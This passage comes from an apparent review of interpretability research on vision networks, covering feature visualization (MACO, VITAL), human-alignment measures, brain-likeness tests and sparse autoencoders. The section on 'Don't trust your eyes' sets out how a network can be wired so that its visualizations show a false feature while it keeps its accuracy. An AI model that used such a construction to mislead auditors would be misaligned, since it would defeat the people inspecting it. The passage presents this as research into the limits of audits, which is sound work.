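One copy of the photograph had the square where it lowered the activation most. Zimmermann and colleagues had put the square in the other copy where it left the activation highest. In a pilot study, however, this was often the background, and people were right 83 per cent of the time without any visualizations. Fel and colleagues therefore put the second square on another object or another part of the same object.

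The analysis used log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Compared with no visualizations, MACO raised the log-odds by 0.69 with the mask and by 0.92 without it. Both versions of MACO were significantly better than the 2017 method, which did not differ significantly from no visualizations.

A person who is right 60 per cent of the time without help (a figure assumed for illustration, not taken from the study) has log-odds of 0.41. Adding 0.69 gives 1.10, or 75 per cent correct, and adding 0.92 gives 1.33, or 79 per cent.

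This benefit is substantial, but the mask did not measurably add to it, since the two MACO groups did not differ significantly. The ViT was the hardest network to predict, with log-odds 0.49 below ResNet-50 and 0.35 below VGG16. The statistical model assumes that each method helps equally on all three networks, so it cannot show that MACO is especially useful for the ViT, the kind of network that motivated it.

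A larger limitation is that all the units were output classes, such as llama, broccoli and cowboy boot. A participant who recognized a llama in the visualization could use general knowledge about llamas to guess that the head matters. The control group had no picture and no class name, so some of MACO's benefit may come from revealing the class. Explanations are most needed for units inside a network, which have no such names.

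### From units to concepts

Another problem is that many inner neurons respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues show one that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and conclude that single neurons may be the wrong thing to study. The alternative is to study concepts, which are directions in the network's activations that combine many neurons.

CRAFT, an earlier method by Fel and several of the same colleagues, finds such directions automatically. It puts the activations for many image crops into a table $A$, with one row per crop, and looks for two smaller tables without negative entries whose product approximates it:

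$$A \approx UW$$

Each row of $W$ is a concept, and $U$ records how strongly each concept is present in each crop. CRAFT then estimates how much each concept matters to the class score and where it appears in an image. In his thesis, Fel argues that this second step is an attribution method applied to concepts rather than pixels.

MACO can draw a concept by optimizing an image until the network's activations point in the concept's direction. Fel and colleagues did this for a ResNet-50 and all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and published the results on the Lens website. For each class, Lens shows the most important concepts, with a MACO image of each and the photograph crops that match it best. It also lists similar concepts from other classes, which can help explain why the network confuses two classes. Showing crops and synthetic images together should make it harder for viewers to see only what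 they expect, although the human study did not test this.

The same technique can reconstruct an image from the activations it produces in a network, which shows what information the network has discarded. The MACO images generated for one ViT contained phantom objects in odd colours. Fel and colleagues take these as a sign that the network ignores hue, probably because its training included images with altered colours.

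### Photographs as competitors

A simpler way to explain a unit is to show the photographs that activate it most. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two photographs would strongly activate a channel of Inception V1, a convolutional network. Participants were right 82 per cent of the time when guided by images from the 2017 method and 92 per cent of the time when guided by natural photographs. They also answered almost four seconds faster with the photographs. The experiment had only 10 participants, but a second one with 23 replicated the result.

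A known weakness of photographs is that they show both what a unit responds to and whatever happens to appear alongside it. The photographs that most strongly activate a unit for dog eyes, for example, also show the rest of the dog. Zimmermann and colleagues found no real advantage for synthetic images even in the covered-square task, which should expose this weakness. Accuracy was 68 per cent with the 2017 method, 66 to 67 per cent with photographs and other alternatives, and 60 per cent with no guide.

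Both studies predate MACO, and Fel and colleagues suggest that the older images did badly partly because they looked unrealistic. But their own study had no group that saw photographs. It shows that MACO is better than no visualization and better than the 2017 method, but not whether it is better than a few well-chosen photographs.

### Can a visualization mislead?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualizations are false. Suppose that unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. They trained a detector $E$ that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, then wired up a new unit:

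$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F - k(1-E))$$

With a large constant $k$, the first term vanishes for photographs, so $A$ equals $F$ and responds to feathers. For synthetic images, the second term vanishes and $A$ equals $D$, so feature visualization produces an image of a doughnut. Applying this to the whole last layer of Inception V1 scrambled every visualization but lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

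This attack requires someone who wants to deceive, but the researchers also found a problem in an ordinary network. They compared the activations caused by a class visualization with those caused by photographs. Through the first two-thirds of Inception V1, the visualization's activations were about as similar to those for photographs of its own class as to those for photographs of unrelated classes. Similarity rose only in the last third. The visualization therefore activates the class unit through largely different intermediate activations than a photograph does, and it may reveal little about how the network processes real images.

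Geirhos and colleagues also prove that a unit's most and least activating images do not determine how it responds to other images. For any rule that predicts activations from these two extremes, some network has the same extremes but differs from the prediction on some image by at least half the unit's range. In the worst case, therefore, no such rule does better than always guessing the midpoint. The result also applies to explanations based on the photographs that activate a unit most. Trained networks are evidently more regular than the worst case, since people in the experiments predicted activations better than chance.

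The attacks and the similarity check used the 2017 method. MACO's better plausibility scores suggest that its images would do better on the check, but Fel and colleagues do not report running it. The proof concerns any method based on maximal activation, including MACO. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it, and advise against relying on them to audit a network that someone else trained. This advice matters for DEEL, whose certification group hoped that explanations could give an authority confidence in a design.

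Fel and colleagues acknowledge that MACO may also hide strange features that a network relies on, such as a faint high-frequency texture, if they are far from the spectrum of natural images. MACO can rearrange the fine detail in its picture but cannot add energy to it, so it may hide the very features an investigator is looking for. Some of the noise that made the 2017 images unreadable may have accurately reflected what the ViT responds to.

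### VITAL

VITAL, which Görgün and colleagues presented in 2025, records how the activations in several layers are distributed for 50 photographs of a class. It then optimizes an image to match those distributions instead of maximizing the activation. Repeated patterns become rare because photographs seldom contain many copies of the same feature, such as an eye. For inner units, VITAL uses the image patches that activate the unit most and gives more weight to activations that contribute to that unit.

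The table shows the percentage of class visualizations that the network itself and CLIP assigned to the right class. The last column gives CLIP's result on real photographs.

| Network | Itself: MACO | Itself: VITAL | CLIP: MACO | CLIP: VITAL | CLIP: photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29 | 100 | 13 | 67 | 69 |
| ConvNeXt | 66 | 100 | 7 | 64 | 66 |
| DenseNet121 | 9 | 100 | 9 | 59 | 71 |
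| ViT-L-16 | 44 | 100 | 4 | 68 | 65 |
| ViT-L-32 | 25 | 90 | 18 | 56 | 66 |

MACO does much worse here than in its own paper, where other classifiers recognized most of its images. The two studies used different networks, classifiers and image sizes. Image size evidently matters. Enlarging the MACO images from 224 to 1,024 pixels a side cut ResNet-50's accuracy on them from 29 to 2 per cent, although Görgün and colleagues found the larger images easier to read. Accuracy may have fallen because MACO optimizes small crops, so the details may be too small when the network sees the whole picture.

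In a study with 58 participants, people also rated VITAL's images higher than MACO's, and their free descriptions of VITAL's images were closer to the true class. Another 42 people did the covered-square task on ResNet-50. For output classes, they were right 100 per cent of the time with VITAL and 93 per cent with MACO. For inner units, the figures were 95 per cent with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the 2017 method. Unlike MACO's own study, this test included inner units, but only nine of them, along with four classes.

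VITAL's images are convincingly more readable, but the case that they explain the network better is less convincing. An image that copies the statistics of 50 dog photographs will look like a dog even if the network doesn't use all the features that make it look like one. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy on the ResNet-50 images fell from 67 to 47 per cent, so the choice of photographs clearly affects the result. Image generators have a more severe form of this problem.

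Their standard visualization of the class "agaric" shows a whole mushroom. When they weighted the activations by how much each contributed to the class score, only the cap and its spore colour remained, which suggests that the network does not rely on the stem. The whole mushroom is easier to recognize, but the cap alone is probably closer to what the network uses.

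## Later tests, 2023 to 2026: are human-like networks more brain-like or easier to interpret?

Harmonization raised networks' scores on the kind of maps they trained on, and results from the animal task suggested that it also changed how a ViT decides. In 2023, Serre's laboratory tested harmonized networks on recordings from monkeys' brains and on images altered to fool the networks. Later studies compared the ClickMe score with other measures of human-likeness and tested whether people can understand what a network's internal features respond to.

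### Predicting neurons in monkeys

Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region of the primate brain, respond to objects and faces. For years, networks that recognized objects more accurately also predicted these responses better. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues found in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) that among recent networks, the more accurate ones predicted the responses worse.

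The researchers used recordings from 95 neurons in two monkeys, each of which saw 14 photographs. The photographs appeared at many positions relative to the monkey's gaze, so the recordings show which parts of a picture made the neurons fire. For each of 135 networks, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts the neurons' activity from the activity in one layer of the network. They tested the model on a photograph left out of the fitting, and divided the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by the highest value that noise in the recordings allows. Each network's score came from its best layer.

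A small ConvNeXt with 74.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses as well as a large ResNet with 84.9 per cent. Learning without labels didn't help, and neither did adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist altered images. Six harmonized networks did significantly better than the best ordinary network at all three recording sites (t-statistics of 5.30, 6.11 and 6.89). The best-fitting units of accurate ordinary networks often responded to the background, while those of harmonized networks usually responded to the same parts of the picture as the neurons.

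This is better evidence than a higher ClickMe score, because harmonization never used brain data. However, the electrodes were in areas that respond strongly to faces, and in images of animals, ClickMe players mostly painted over the faces. Harmonized networks may fit these neurons well because the networks give faces more weight. The neurons also responded to other objects, but 28 photographs are too few to show whether the advantage extends to the rest of the inferotemporal cortex.

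### Image changes that fool a network

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) studied small image changes that make a network give a different answer. For 283 networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they measured how large the change had to be and how closely its location matched the ClickMe map.

More accurate networks needed larger changes (a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy), but the changes fell less on the regions people use (−0.53). The correlation between the changes and the human maps was −0.15 for the most accurate network (89.6 per cent accuracy) and 0.38 for MixNet-L (79.0 per cent).

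The researchers also harmonized 14 networks, and the changes that fooled these networks matched the human maps better than the changes that fooled any ordinary network. On a picture of a monkey, for example, the change distorted the face and left the rest of the picture unchanged. A harmonized ResNet-50 was 14 per cent more accurate than an adversarially trained one but withstood smaller changes, with an average size of 14.69 against 23.95.

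The better match with human maps is unsurprising because the changes that fool a network depend on its gradients, and harmonization trains those gradients to resemble ClickMe maps. Linsley and colleagues argue that people would be more likely to notice changes to important regions, or to be misled by them too. That is plausible, but the study compared the changes with maps and did not measure how people responded to the altered pictures.

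### The turning point and robust networks

In 2025, Linsley and colleagues repeated the ClickMe comparison with hundreds of networks from a public library. They measured accuracy on a corrected version of ImageNet that allows several labels per picture. On this test, 111 networks matched people and four did better. Among the best-aligned networks at each level of accuracy, alignment rose with accuracy up to a turning point and then fell. The network at the turning point, an adversarially trained Wide ResNet50, captured about half the variance in the human maps.

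The researchers then looked for design choices that could explain the differences. Training data and training methods were related to alignment below the turning point, but not above it. In a similar analysis of the monkey recordings, neither size, training data nor type of architecture explained the differences among the more accurate networks. The decline is well documented, but its cause is unknown, and these results don't support blaming it on scale alone.

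The best-aligned network had learned to resist altered images, which raises the question of whether robustness is enough to produce human-like maps. The 1-Lipschitz networks built with DEEL's software suggest that it may be, since the one in Fel's thesis matched human maps better than a harmonized ResNet-50 without having trained on them. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained such networks with a loss that pushes the scores of different classes apart and penalizes images too close to the boundary between them. For two separable classes, they prove that an ideal network $f$ has a useful property: the point

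$$x - f(x)\,\nabla f(x)$$

lies exactly on the decision boundary. The gradient gives the shortest route to the other class, and the score gives the distance. A saliency map then marks the pixels that would have to change for the network to change its answer.

Their ResNet-50 showed the same high alignment with ClickMe, but its ImageNet accuracy was 67 per cent, against 75 for an ordinary ResNet-50. Doubling its parameters raised this only to 70. Training also took three to six times longer.

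Smooth gradients could explain part of the high alignment, but Serrurier and colleagues found that the maps reflected what the network used. On ImageNet, the correlation between a region's importance and the drop in score when noise replaced that region was 0.240, compared with 0.004 for an ordinary network. This makes it less likely that the maps only look human. The evidence is not conclusive, because Muzellec and colleagues had raised the faithfulness of ordinary saliency maps just by filtering them.

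Robustness can therefore produce high ClickMe scores without making a network more brain-like. It did not improve predictions of monkey neurons, whereas harmonization improved both the scores and the predictions.

### Do measures of human-likeness agree?

In *How aligned are different alignment metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared strategy alignment across 42 networks with other measures, such as how well a network predicts the responses of neurons in several visual areas, how closely its mistakes match people's, and how well it matches people's choices of the odd one out of three pictures. Strategy alignment did not correlate significantly with any of the other measures.

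Because the researchers compared many pairs of measures, they set a strict threshold, a p-value below 0.0009, which for 42 networks requires a correlation of about 0.5. The harmonization paper's correlation of 0.51 between ClickMe alignment and similarity to people on the animal task would barely have passed. The test could have missed a moderate relationship, but probably not a strong one. Other measures also agreed poorly with one another. Across 80 networks, the average correlation among 69 of them was only 0.198.

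Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, found similar disagreement in a more controlled experiment. They trained the same architecture with 11 mixtures of two goals, classifying images and modelling what images look like. A coefficient $\alpha$ set the mixture, from 0 for classification only to 1 for modelling only. ClickMe alignment was highest at $\alpha = 0.3$, while the match with people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures was highest at 0.8. Most other measures peaked between 0.5 and 0.6. Since the architecture stayed the same, the results show that changing the training mixture alone can make a network more human-like in one respect and less so in another.

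### Can people understand the features?

For an engineer who has to certify a network, human-likeness matters mainly if it makes the network easier to understand. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) point out that researchers have built many explanation methods but have seldom measured how interpretable the networks themselves are. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this for six vision transformers in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*.

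Because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, they tested features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If $a$ is the activation vector of one image patch, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(Wa+b), \qquad \hat{a} = Dz$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $D$ is a feature, and $z$ records how strongly each feature is present. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ to make $\hat{a}$ as close as possible to $a$. Here $K$ was 38, and most of the dictionaries had 7,680 features for activation vectors of 768 numbers. CRAFT solves a similar problem under different constraints.

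An earlier study supports choosing features over neurons. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports that 481 participants found dictionary features consistently more interpretable than neurons in both networks tested. Colin is a doctoral student supervised by Serre and Nuria Oliver.

The researchers also replaced the older task of choosing which of two pictures activates a unit more. In a control experiment, they swapped the strongly activating example images for uninformative ones. Accuracy should have fallen to chance, 50 per cent, but participants were right 60.0 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a ViT. They could rule out the wrong picture without understanding the unit, and this helped more with the ResNet-50 than with the ViT.

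In the new tasks, participants saw a MACO image of a feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heat maps showing where it responds in each. One group clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph (localizability). Another group described the feature in words and rated their confidence (semanticity).

To score a click, let $p$ be the share of pixels with a heat-map value no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and $p_\mu$ the corresponding share for the map's average value. The localizability score is

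$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a feature responds to a small area, so that 80 per cent of the pixels are below the average. A click at the 90th percentile then scores 0.75. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks on this feature would average only 0.35. The scale therefore penalises features that respond to small areas, which matters for the results below.

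A description's plausibility is its similarity to image crops of the feature, measured with CLIP, and agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions. The researchers chose the three features that mattered most for classifying each of 559 ImageNet photographs, which gave about 6,000 features in all. They analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed their quality checks.

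Four of the networks are foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. The other two, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled images. ViT-B matches the foundation models in size, and ViT-S is smaller.

| Network | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
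|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although they were worst at locating its features and agreed least about what those features were.

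The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with heat maps from another attribution method, ViT-B still came first with 73.8, but DINOv3 reached 72.4 and CLIP 72.2, both ahead of ViT-S at 69.2. The comparison also depends on a single supervised network of the matching size. The test may favour supervised networks, because the researchers selected features for their importance in classifying ImageNet photographs. Foundation models may have clearer features that matter for other tasks.

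### What predicts interpretability?

Colin and colleagues then correlated the scores with other properties of the six networks. Locality measures how concentrated a feature's response is in a small part of the image. Fine similarity measures whether a network's judgments of small differences between similar images match people's. Coarse similarity measures whether it groups broad categories as people do. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

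| Property | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at outlining objects | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Strategy alignment | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Fine similarity (NIGHTS dataset) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Coarse similarity (THINGS dataset) | 0.84* | 0.85* | 0.85* |
| Locality | 0.91* | 0.99* | 0.82* |

Locality is the most convincing predictor. People can more easily work out what a feature detects if it responds only to a dog's ear than if it responds across half the picture. The scoring formula can't explain the result, since it puts local features at a disadvantage. The evidence for coarse similarity is weaker because the correlations on a second dataset, 0.6 to 0.71, were not significant.

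The other conclusions are harder to support because, with six networks, only correlations above about 0.81 are significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to capability, but correlations as low as −0.77 are also compatible with a trade-off. For strategy alignment, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.14 runs from about −0.76 to 0.85, so a strong relationship in either direction is still possible.

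None of the six networks was harmonized, and harmonization raises alignment far above the range of ordinary networks. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether harmonization would make features easier to understand. It does, however, undermine the assumption that a network must have understandable features if it relies on the same parts of an image as people do.

### Training a network on human judgements

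*Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) describes a smaller experiment on a network whose alignment had been changed directly. It compared DINOv2 and DINOv3 with a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on NIGHTS, a dataset of people's judgements about which images look more alike. The experiment used the clicking task, and the analysis covered responses from 119 people.

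| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Agreement with NIGHTS (%) | Localizability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84 | 86.8 | 71.2 |
| DINOv3 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 78.1 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 77 | 95.5 | 86.8 |

Fine-tuning raised localizability by almost 16 points, to about the level of the supervised ViT-B. This seems to contradict the six-network study, in which agreement with NIGHTS did not predict interpretability. The two findings could both hold if training on human judgements helps by making features more local. The fine-tuned features did respond to smaller areas, and ordinary networks can agree with NIGHTS without having local features.

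The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation across unrelated networks, but it involves only one fine-tuned network. The network's accuracy fell by 7 points, and the researchers describe its features as visually less rich. Simpler features may be easier to find because they contain less information.

The same test could be run on networks trained to match people's coarse judgements. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) presents a method for training such networks, AligNet, which improved agreement with people on three sets of similarity judgements for every network tested. Running the clicking task on a ViT before and after harmonization would show how training on ClickMe maps affects the result.

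### Fel's turn to dictionary learning

Fel moved to Harvard's Kempner Institute in 2024 and concentrated on dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes CRAFT and sparse autoencoders. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed a serious flaw in sparse autoencoders, which can learn very different features when trained twice on the same data. They paired the features from two runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.54 for a standard autoencoder on DINOv2.

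Their solution is to build each feature $d_i$ from real activations:

$$d_i = \sum_j m_{ij}\,c_j + \lambda_i, \qquad m_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j m_{ij} = 1$$

The $c_j$ are 32,000 representative points from the network's activations, and the weights $m_{ij}$ mix them into an average. The correction $\lambda_i$ lets the feature move slightly away from that average. Stability rose to 0.93, and the features still explained 89.3 per cent of the variance in the activations, against 89.5 for the standard method.

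Some of this stability comes from the method's design, because averages of real activations can vary less. A stable feature can also still describe the network poorly. In a more persuasive test, with known answers, the researchers made collages of four objects and checked whether single features identified each object. On DINOv2, the new method was right 94 per cent of the time and the standard one 81 per cent.

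The features they found in DINOv2 included one for the shadows of dogs, one for barbers but not their clients, and one for the edges of petals. These names are tentative because they come from looking at the images that activate each feature. In the study by Colin and colleagues, people were most confident about DINOv2's features and worst at locating them.

Fel's next study of DINOv2, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), describes how different tasks use different features. Outlining objects relies on boundary features, and judging depth on three families of visual cues. Classification relies on "Elsewhere" detectors, which respond everywhere except on the object. Such features would be hard to locate with a click, which may help explain DINOv2's low score.

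The study also questions whether a concept is a direction at all. In a transformer, each attention head outputs a weighted average of several vectors, and the network adds the outputs of all the heads. The possible averages from one head fill a region with those vectors at its corners. Adding every point of one region $P$ to every point of another region $Q$ gives their Minkowski sum:

$$P + Q = \{\,p+q : p \in P,\; q \in Q\,\}$$

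A patch showing a brown, fluffy rabbit could then combine a point near "rabbit" in a region for animals with points near "brown" and "fluffy" in regions for colour and texture. On this view, a concept is a region, which sparse autoencoders and MACO's drawings of concepts only approximate with directions. The architecture makes this plausible, but the evidence that DINOv2 organizes its concepts this way is preliminary.

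In February 2026, the Kempner Institute announced that Fel was leaving for Goodfire, an interpretability company. Fel told Lang (2026), in *A Beautiful Puzzle*, that he would be able to continue his own research there for at least three years and work with Ekdeep Singh Lubana, his co-author on the autoencoder paper. He has studied the geometry of vision networks, and now wants to find the algorithms they carry out and describe them briefly enough for a researcher to check. He is usually optimistic that findings about one network will carry over to others, but sometimes worries that researchers will have to start again with every new model.
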